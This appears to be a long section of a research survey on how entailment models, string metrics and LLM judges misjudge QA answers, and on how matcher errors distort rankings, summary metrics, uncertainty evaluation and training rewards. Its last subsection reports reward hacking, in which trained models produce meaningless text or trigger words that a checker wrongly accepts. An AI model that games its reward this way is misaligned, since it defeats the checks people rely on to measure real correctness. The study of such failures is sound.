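An entailment evaluator can misjudge answers even after its developers have decided how much detail an answer may add or omit. The NLI model may lack a fact that connects the submitted answer to the gold answer, or it may have learned shortcuts from its training data that have little to do with meaning. The gold answer may also be wrong, in which case even a perfect comparison leads to the wrong verdict.

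### Facts that connect two answers

One NQ-Open question asks what Beijing was previously known as, and the gold answer is "Peking". Kamalloo and colleagues point out that "Jicheng", an ancient name for the city, is also correct. Neither name implies the other, so they conclude that a judge needs outside knowledge here. They consider a language model a reasonable judge because it retains facts from training.

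Definitions of entailment differ on whether outside knowledge is allowed. The TAC guidelines permit common background knowledge, while Chen, Choi and Durrett expect the premise to contain everything that supports the hypothesis. Permitting background knowledge creates a problem, because some background facts connect the two answers while others answer the question by themselves. A fact is of the second kind if the hypothesis still follows from it when the premise is removed.

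A judge who knows that LA is short for Los Angeles still needs the gold answer to tell whether "LA" is where the Red Hot Chili Peppers were formed. But if the question asks for an old name for Beijing, a judge who knows that Jicheng is one can accept "Jicheng" without looking at the gold answer, because that knowledge is enough to answer the question.

| Gold answer | Candidate | Fact that connects them | Does the fact answer the question by itself? |
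|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | LA | LA is short for Los Angeles | no |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | a metre is 100 cm | no |
| 1960 | July 4, 1960 | the day the US flag gained its 50th star | yes |
| Tulsa, Oklahoma | the East Side of town | *The Outsiders* takes place in Tulsa | yes |
| Peking | Jicheng | Jicheng is an old name for Beijing | yes |

The flag example needs an outside fact only if the gold answer is the premise. If the system's answer is the premise, "July 4, 1960" entails "1960" on its own.

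EVOUNA includes the question of where the greasers, a gang in the novel *The Outsiders*, live, with "Tulsa" as the reference answer. Two language models answered that they live on the East Side of town, and Wang and colleagues marked both replies incorrect. An NLI model with knowledge of the novel's setting could infer "Tulsa" from either reply and would accept both. More knowledge can therefore make an entailment evaluator agree less with human judgments.

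Some grading prompts make a similar distinction between kinds of facts. The judge in *Return or Revise?* must accept aliases, abbreviations and different date formats, but not entities merely related to the gold answer, or answers broader or narrower than it. Under these rules "LA" passes, but "Jicheng" passes only if the judge treats it as another name for the gold answer or finds it in the alias list.

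Sometimes no fact connects two correct answers to the same question. For example, "Jupiter" and "Mars" can both be correct although neither entails the other. Yotkova and colleagues give this as a reason CAP scored alternative-correct answers far below paraphrases.

Such answers made up 579 of the 2,997 (19%) that real models gave. Those from Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.27 on average, while its wrong answers scored 0.39. The share of such answers may be lower on other benchmarks, because these questions came from multiple-choice tests and can have several right answers once the options are removed.

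Yotkova and colleagues suggest that an NLI model with broader knowledge could score alternative-correct answers better. But their instructions for generating these answers ruled out entailment between the candidate and the gold answer. A model with more knowledge could recognise such an answer as correct only by checking it against the facts, which is a different task from matching.

### Units, rounding and dates

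Other missing facts are simple enough for a program to supply. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf NLI models often fail to equate a number in digits with the same number in words, and often accept a nearby date as a match. Its method therefore converts all numbers to digits before the comparison and checks numbers and dates in stages. A program could convert units in the same way, leaving the NLI model to compare the rest of the answer.

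Rounding is harder because someone has to choose a tolerance, and no fact determines what it should be. Kamalloo and colleagues treat "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as equivalent, which accepts a difference of 0.02 degrees. The SimpleQA prompt sets a tolerance through its examples for "120k".

### Answers in other languages

Matching a name in another language or script also requires a fact that connects it to the gold answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) supplies such facts by giving its LLM judge, M-Prometheus-14B, a gold answer in the language of the response, an English version and a list of English aliases.

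In a pilot with 1,440 responses, the judge's balanced accuracy was 77.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on correct answers and accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing would give 50%. A smaller version of the judge reached 72.1%. Supplying names and translations was not enough to make the judge reliable.

Evaluators also need to decide whether to accept a correct answer in an unexpected language. Under its instructions, M-Prometheus should not penalise such an answer. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a benchmark in Indian languages, marks a response incorrect if its language differs from that of the question. The same correct answer could therefore pass one evaluation and fail the other, regardless of how much the judge knows.

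Evidence is especially scarce for languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual evaluations, and low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight. Yotkova and colleagues tested CAP only in English.

### Word overlap as a shortcut

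NLI models can also make mistakes when they need no outside knowledge. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models often accept a hypothesis because all its words appear in the premise. They used templates to build HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs but not in the other half, which includes pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

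They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, and tested them on HANS. All four were nearly always right when the correct label was entailment. When it was not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's test set but 0% on the HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

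The training data helps explain this. In MNLI, 2,158 examples with full word overlap were entailments and only 261 were not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could use the negation to classify them and still rely on word overlap otherwise.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples similar to those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. The models also improved on some, but not all, of the kinds of sentences left out of the added data. The fault therefore lies largely in the training data, and developers can reduce it if they know which constructions to cover.

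*UNMASK* (2026) found the same weakness in BERT. After ordinary training, BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS pairs that share words but lack entailment. The paper's method for detecting and countering shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, which is still close to guessing.

### Clues in the hypothesis alone

Models can also guess many NLI labels without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label for 67% of Bowman and colleagues' test pairs and about 53% of MNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would be correct for about 35% of the pairs in each set.

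The clues came from how crowdworkers wrote their sentences. Workers often negated the premise to produce a contradiction, added a purpose to produce a neutral sentence, and replaced an exact number with "some" or "at least" to produce an entailed one. Full NLI models seemed to use these clues too. The best of the three models Gururangan and colleagues tested was right on 93.4% of the pairs that the simple classifier got right, but on only 72.7% of the others.

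Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. One was SciTail, where the model scored 66.6%, against 60.0% for always guessing the most common label. SciTail's hypotheses are science questions and answers rewritten as statements, much like the inputs to some answer evaluators.

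Poliak and colleagues note that such a model may be using either quirks of the data or knowledge of the world. For example, "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" is true regardless of the premise. A matcher that accepted a candidate from world knowledge alone would again be answering the question itself instead of comparing the candidate with the reference answer.

How clues in the hypothesis affect answer matching depends on which answer is used as the hypothesis. Balamurali and Cheng use the gold answer, so every system's reply to a question is compared with the same hypothesis, including any clue in it. Q-squared uses the answer from the reply, so a "not" or an "at least" in that answer could change its score. A vague answer such as "at least 50" might score higher, because vague quantities often appeared with the entailment label in the training data.

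Later studies suggest that the problem persists with newer models and data. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on hypotheses known to contain clues than on those without them, although the premises it received had no useful information. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that NLI datasets written by language models instead of crowdworkers also contain clues in the hypothesis.

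Large language models also take shortcuts. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that they rely partly on how common the words in each sentence are, and that further training on NLI data strengthens this tendency. Training an LLM judge on NLI data might therefore make it rely more on word frequency. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models did better on inference when the two sentences shared more words, but the sentences with less overlap also tended to be longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

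### Negation and numbers

The shortcuts for overlap and negation can produce opposite verdicts on the same reply. Suppose the gold answer is "Edward Hopper" and the reply is "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". With the reply as the premise, a model that relied on overlap would accept it, because it contains every word of the gold answer. A model that treated an unmatched "not" as a sign of contradiction would reject it, but would also reject the correct reply "Edward Hopper, not Norman Rockwell".

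*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) shows how to detect this reliance on single words. The researchers added "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing the correct label. They also added "and true is true", which lowers the word overlap with the premise, and built a separate test of reasoning with numbers. A developer could make the same additions to pairs of gold and candidate answers and count how many verdicts change.

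Language models have had trouble with negation too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found GPT-3 and similar models insensitive to negation, with larger models doing no better unless they had been trained to follow instructions. It also cites a 2026 audit in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. That audit concerned ethical decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about judging short answers.

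The evidence on numbers has become outdated faster. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) found that GPT-4 and other models of its time were persistently weak at arithmetic and comparing numbers, but current models have long surpassed them. Small NLI models have not improved in the same way, and evaluators still use them. CAP, for example, relies on a version of DeBERTa.

### Overlap when both inputs repeat the question

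An entailment model that relied on shared words would have the same fault that entailment was supposed to fix. Attaching the question could make this worse, because it adds the same words to both inputs. For the question "Where was George Washington born?", the gold answer "Virginia" and the wrong candidate "Maryland" share no words, so their token F1 is 0. With the question in front, each text has six words and they share five, which gives a token F1 of 0.83. Rewriting the question and answer as a statement does not help, since "George Washington was born in Virginia" and "George Washington was born in Maryland" overlap just as much.

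The strict form of the shortcut would still reject "Maryland" because that word is not in the premise, but it would accept "rain" when the premise is the gold answer "infrequent rain".

Word overlap does not seem to dominate how newer NLI models score factual answers. CAP's statements repeat the question's content whether the answer is right or wrong, yet a randomly chosen paraphrase scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong answer 93% of the time. Balamurali and Cheng's NLI model, which also received the question twice, rejected correct answers more often than it accepted wrong ones.

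Repeating the question can even make an NLI model too strict. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that entailment probabilities fell, even for almost identical answers, when each answer was put into a template with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". It attributes the drop to the format, which was unlike the model's training data, and the template was turned off by default. The evidence is a short note on one model, without figures, but it is a reason to test an input format before relying on it.

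False acceptances still occur. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small NLI model to group answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions by two-way entailment. Of 200 checked pairs that the model had treated as equivalent, 8% were clearly not equivalent.

### Wrong gold answers, ambiguous questions and open lists

Better knowledge and training data would improve the comparison with the gold answer, but some gold answers are themselves a poor standard. The examples below come from Natural Questions and NQ-Open, and either Wang and colleagues or Kamalloo and colleagues identified each problem.

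| Question | Gold answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Was *Star Wars* a book or a movie first? | film | the novel came out first |
| What is the largest ethnic group in Mexico today? | K'iche | the correct answer is Mestizos |
| What season does Bart Bass die in *Gossip Girl*? | ( | the answer is missing |
| When does the next episode of *iZombie* air? | a date in 2018 | the answer depends on when someone asks |
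| List of strict nature reserves in the Philippines | six places | the list is incomplete |

The gold answer to the first question, "film", is wrong. A perfect NLI model would reject the correct answer, "a book", because it contradicts "film", and would accept "a movie", so improving the model would only make the wrong verdict more certain. If 4% of a benchmark's gold answers were wrong in this way, a system that answered every question correctly would score 96% under perfect matching. A judge that used its own knowledge could do better, but it would have to overrule the gold answer, which LLM judges do inconsistently.

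The other problems also lie outside the comparison between answers. Kamalloo and colleagues give two dates for the next *iZombie* episode, May 7 and February 26, 2018, and either could be right. Neither the question nor the gold answer shows when the person asked, so a matcher cannot determine which date applies. In the nature reserves example, the gold answers confirm the six places they contain but provide no evidence that a seventh is wrong.

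People also disagree about such questions. Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators disagreed mostly about questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date, such as one about the corporate tax rate in Great Britain.

A gold answer can also go out of date. *CFMatch* mentions a 2016 benchmark in which the gold answer for the world's tallest building is the Burj Khalifa. Adding aliases would cover other names for the Burj Khalifa, but not the name of a taller building completed later.

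Wang and colleagues removed 590 of 3,610 Natural Questions items (16%) because the answer changes over time or the gold answer has a severe fault. They removed only 62 of 2,000 TriviaQA items (3%). They kept questions with simple factual errors, such as the one about *Star Wars*, so the 16% does not include those.

Newer benchmarks have similar faults. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) describes a question whose answer is $720 if the fee for a workshop is included and $220 if it is not. The records refer to the workshop in the past tense but give it a date after the question was asked. Both answers are therefore defensible, but the benchmark accepts only $720.

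Developers need evidence from outside a benchmark to repair it, but first they have to find the doubtful items. One way is to look for questions that strong models get wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic language model, did this for a set of Arabic benchmarks and removed the faulty items. For about half of the removed items, at least two judges attributed the fault to an incorrect gold answer.

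However, disagreement with strong models is only a reason to check the gold answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the benchmark's. The gold answer was wrong in 23.8% of the cases checked and right in 65.4%. Most of the rest were uncertain. Replacing the gold answer with the models' choice would therefore have introduced more errors than it fixed.

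Some disputes over gold answers remain open even after a check. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, reviewed questions that one system had answered confidently without receiving credit. It corrected many gold answers but left about 95 disputed ones unchanged because they could not be proved wrong.

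## Whether a better matcher changes any conclusion

Token F1 misjudges many answers, but a defender can argue that the errors cancel out, because researchers seldom need to know whether one particular answer is correct. Researchers use matchers to rank systems, check summaries, choose which answers to show a user, compare hallucination detectors and train models. Errors that are harmless in one of these uses can reverse the result in another.

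### Rankings of systems

Suppose a matcher rejects the same share of every system's correct answers and accepts the same share of its wrong ones. Then

measured accuracy = false acceptance rate + (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate) × true accuracy

String matching in EVOUNA rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 4% of wrong ones. At those rates, a system with a true accuracy of 80% would score 64.8%, and one with 75% would score 61.0%. Both scores are far too low, but the better system still ranks first. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.8, so by a rough calculation researchers would need more than twice as many questions to be equally sure that the difference isn't due to chance.

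The order of the systems can change if the matcher's error rates differ between them, as they do when one system writes longer answers. Suppose ten questions each have a two-word gold answer. System A gets seven right, always in the gold answer's exact words. System B gets nine right, but in six-word phrases that contain the gold answer. Both systems' wrong answers share no words with the gold answers.

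| System | True accuracy | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 45 | 90 |

Each of B's correct answers has a token F1 of 2 × 2 / (2 + 6), or 0.5, so B trails by 25 points when it should lead by 20. If B added one extra word per answer instead of four, it would score 72 and stay just ahead. With two extra words, it would score 60 and fall behind. Testing more questions would not help, because the extra words lower the score of every correct answer B gives. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, InstructGPT similarly ranked last under exact match, although people ranked one version of it first.

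A better matcher may not change the conclusions when systems answer in a similar style. BEM ranked Bulian and colleagues' three SQuAD systems in the same order as token F1 did, and its estimate of the gap between the top two was no better. With all the gold answers, Luke was ahead of XLNet by 1.0 points under BEM and 0.8 under token F1, but the gap was 0.1 points by human judgment.

### Scores for summaries

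Metrics that evaluate a summary through questions and answers average many verdicts, so errors have another chance to cancel out. In *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch and Roth (2022) tested whether better ways of comparing answers improve two such metrics. QAEval measures how much important content a summary covers by generating questions from a human-written summary and answering them from the summary under test. FEQA measures faithfulness by generating questions from the summary under test and answering them from the original document.

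The researchers compared answers by exact match, token F1, BERTScore and LERC. They also tried a version of QAEval with no comparison, which counts an answer as correct whenever the question-answering model predicts that the question is answerable. One researcher labelled 600 pairs of answers as the same or different in meaning, to measure each method's accuracy. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the resulting summary scores agreed with expert ratings.

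The table gives QAEval's results on the TAC 2008 dataset, which has summaries from 58 systems, and the SummEval dataset, which has summaries from 16. "Systems" is the correlation for system averages, and "summaries" is the correlation for individual summaries.

| Comparison | TAC: accuracy | TAC: systems | TAC: summaries | SummEval: accuracy | SummEval: systems | SummEval: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
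| Exact match | 64.5% | 0.74 | 0.29 | 78.5% | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Token F1 | 84.0% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 79.5% | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 79.5% | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| LERC | 85.0% | 0.68 | 0.39 | 88.0% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| None | – | 0.63 | 0.37 | – | 0.70 | 0.26 |

On TAC 2008, exact match was by far the least accurate comparison but had the highest correlation for systems, although its lead over LERC was not statistically significant. For individual summaries, it did worst on both datasets. Deutsch and Roth suggest that more of the noise cancels out for systems because a system's average covers many more questions than one summary's score.

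They also point out that comparing answers helps only if some of them are wrong. The SummEval summaries were very faithful, with an average consistency rating of 4.7 out of 5, and the question-answering model did reasonably well on them, so accepting every answer did little harm. On TAC 2008 the model made more mistakes, and comparing the answers improved the ranking of systems.

LERC had no advantage in FEQA either. FEQA's correlations with faithfulness ratings ranged only from 0.10 to 0.13 and were highest with token F1. Summarisation systems copy heavily from their source, so matching answers usually share words.

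*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found a much larger effect from changing only the answer comparison in its metric, which classifies summaries as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives balanced accuracy on validation data from six datasets.

| Comparison | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4% |
| Token F1 | 71.7% |
| LERC, original version | 71.8% |
| None (answerability only) | 73.3% |
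| LERC, built on RoBERTa | 77.3% |
| LERC, built on QuIP | 77.5% |

QuIP is a version of RoBERTa trained further on questions and answers. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Deutsch and Roth used the original LERC, which was hardly better than token F1 in Fabbri and colleagues' study too. Only the versions built on stronger models made a clear difference. Fabbri and colleagues also judged individual summaries, with somewhat more than ten answers each, so errors were less likely to cancel out than in a system's average.

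Their figures may overstate how well the best version of LERC performs, because they had chosen the metric's other components to work well with it. Even so, the choice of answer comparison method mattered about as much as the choice of question generator, which changed accuracy by up to 10.5 points. The choice of question-answering model changed it by less than 2 points. Q-squared's results fit this pattern, since NLI improved its judgments of individual replies but barely affected its ranking of systems.

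### Answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

A question-answering system can return several answers and guarantee that, for example, at least 90% of its sets contain a correct one. A smaller set is more useful. Bulian and colleagues built such sets from Luke's answers to SQuAD questions with a method called conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Luke assigns a probability to each candidate answer for a group of calibration questions, whose correct answers are known.
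2. For each question, the program records the probability of the highest-ranked correct answer.
3. It finds the cut-off that 90% of the recorded probabilities reach, with a small adjustment for the limited number of questions.
4. For a new question, it returns every candidate whose probability reaches the cut-off.

The guarantee holds if the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The matcher is used in the second step. Suppose Luke gives "Napoleon" a probability of 0.60 and "Napoleon's" 0.02, and only "Napoleon's" is a gold answer. Exact matching records 0.02, while a matcher that treats the two as equivalent records 0.60. Low values like 0.02 lower the cut-off, which gives every new question a longer list.

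The table gives the average number of answers per question.

| Answers counted as correct | 95% target | 90% target | 80% target | 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD's gold answers only | 18.16 | 11.31 | 5.31 | 3.28 |
| Also those that people rated equivalent | 8.41 | 4.31 | 2.02 | 1.37 |
| Those accepted by token F1 | 13.92 | 6.86 | 2.97 | 1.99 |
| Those accepted by BEM | 8.74 | 4.26 | 2.16 | 1.51 |

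At the 90% target, human equivalence ratings cut the average set from 11.31 answers to 4.31. BEM did as well as the human ratings, and token F1 gave nearly two-thirds of the reduction. Both automatic matchers accept some wrong answers, so the researchers had to correct the calibration for false acceptances. All four versions met their targets.

When exact matching rejects a correct answer, it can only lower that question's recorded probability. The cut-off depends on the questions with the lowest recorded probabilities, so these errors cannot cancel out.

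*COIN*, by Wang and colleagues, instead returns one answer or none. It answers only if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, and aims to keep the share of wrong answers among those it gives below a chosen limit. To set the threshold, it counts the errors among calibration answers and adds a safety margin. With one of its two formulas, the upper limit on the true error rate is

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

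where m is the number of calibration answers below the threshold and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.05. If the matcher marks 40 of 500 answers wrong, the observed rate is 8% and the upper limit is 13.5%. *COIN* chooses the highest threshold that keeps this limit within the target.

If half of those 40 answers were actually correct, the upper limit should have been 9.5%, and the system would withhold answers unnecessarily. False acceptances are more dangerous, because the true error rate could then exceed the target even though the calculation was correct.

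When Wang and colleagues used two-way entailment to judge correctness on TriviaQA, the average error rate stayed below the target, even with a tenth of the data for calibration. But they also used the same entailment test to score the final answers, so the result confirms that the statistics work but not that the test scored answers correctly.

### Uncertainty and hallucination detection

Researchers also use matchers to test methods that detect a language model's wrong answers, often called hallucinations. A detector assigns each answer an uncertainty score, the matcher labels the answer correct or wrong, and ROC AUC measures how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

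Some labelling errors are harmless here. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of those labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the matcher's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, then

measured ROC AUC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true ROC AUC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.9, detectors with true values of 0.80 and 0.70 would score 0.74 and 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5, the value for guessing, but stay in the same order. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such errors favour no method, but that the results become biased if the matcher's errors and the uncertainty scores depend on the same factor.

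Length is such a factor. One common uncertainty score multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so longer answers seem less certain. Many studies label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. If the gold answer has two words, a correct reply that contains it falls below 0.3 once it reaches 12 words. A detector that flags the reply for its length is then counted as having caught an error, although the model made none.

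Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven matchers, on four models and four datasets, and found that the methods' ranking changed with the matcher. Answer length alone competed well with real uncertainty methods when string overlap or general text similarity judged correctness, but it ranked last when the judge was an LLM or AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency.

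Four people also judged each of 450 answers. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed most closely with their judgments, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the gold answer and ignores extra words. The ranking of uncertainty methods was more stable across these three matchers than across the others.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared detectors using labels from ROUGE-L and from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives ROC AUC for Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions.

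| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own words were, fell from third to fifth. Perplexity's score fell by 31%. The paper gives the fall as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score instead of the original one. The effect was smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, and half the detectors scored higher on average with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy still replaced eRank as the best detector.

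The two detectors that ROUGE-L ranked highest, eRank and Eigenscore, analyse the model's internal representations. For Mistral, their scores correlated with answer length at 0.80 and 0.89. In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. With four repetitions, ROC AUC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The judge also made mistakes. Its agreement with human labels was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L, on 200 answers chosen to include many where the two methods disagreed. That selection makes both methods look worse than they would on typical answers.

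Length can also be a genuine sign of error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the answers that the judge labelled wrong still tended to be longer. When the prompt included sample answers, the average length of several replies detected Mistral's errors better than every other method except semantic entropy. This differs from Santilli and colleagues' result, perhaps because they measured the length of a single answer and used other models.

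Replacing ROUGE-L with an NLI model does not necessarily make scoring more reliable. The NLI method SummaC was worse than ROUGE-L at separating the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected. Its ROC AUC was 0.78 for both models, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE-L. A matcher can also share errors with the method under test. Santilli and colleagues warn that this can happen when one language model supplies both the uncertainty scores and the correctness labels. The same risk arises if two-way entailment is used both to group answers for semantic entropy and to decide which are correct.

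### Rewards in training

When a matcher supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, its errors affect what the model learns. The most detailed measurements come from mathematics, where rule-based checkers compare a final answer with the gold answer and allow for some differences in notation.

These checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that one checker had rejected. Two language models both labelled the same 38.5% as correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were words in the answer, formatting and notation.

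Xu and colleagues then measured how false rejections affect training. The model attempted each question eight times, and the training method favoured attempts that scored above the question's average, so the model learned nothing from a question if the checker rejected all eight. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts for 50% of the questions, while the two language models did so for 35%.

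Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how much rejecting correct answers during training lowers a model's final accuracy. The rule-based checkers they tested missed 14% of correct answers on average, and missed more when stronger models wrote the answers. They added a small language model to re-examine every answer the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Training took about 26% longer. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

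False acceptances did more damage. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small checker, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, its recall of correct ones rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when they used it to train a model, its rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same model's answers did not improve. The model had learned to produce meaningless text that the checker accepted, and the model's accuracy eventually collapsed. Its peak accuracy was 55.6%, lower than with the original checker.

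In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors multiply both the training signal and the gap between two systems in a ranking by 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate. Models can often tolerate the weaker signal. In one study they cite, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

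A false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger is different, because training reinforces whatever triggers it. In another study in the survey, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing one word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In contrast, false acceptances caused by incomplete tests of computer programs raised one model's training reward by about 8 points but left its accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

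A matcher's agreement with people on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to use as a reward, and its design may matter more. Huang and colleagues also trained with a checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. BEM and NLI models also give verdicts without written reasoning, which may make them harder to exploit, but the study did not train with either.

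A model trained with an entailment reward could also exploit it even if the NLI model made no errors. A list of every plausible answer passes the candidate-to-gold test, so training could teach the model to produce such lists.
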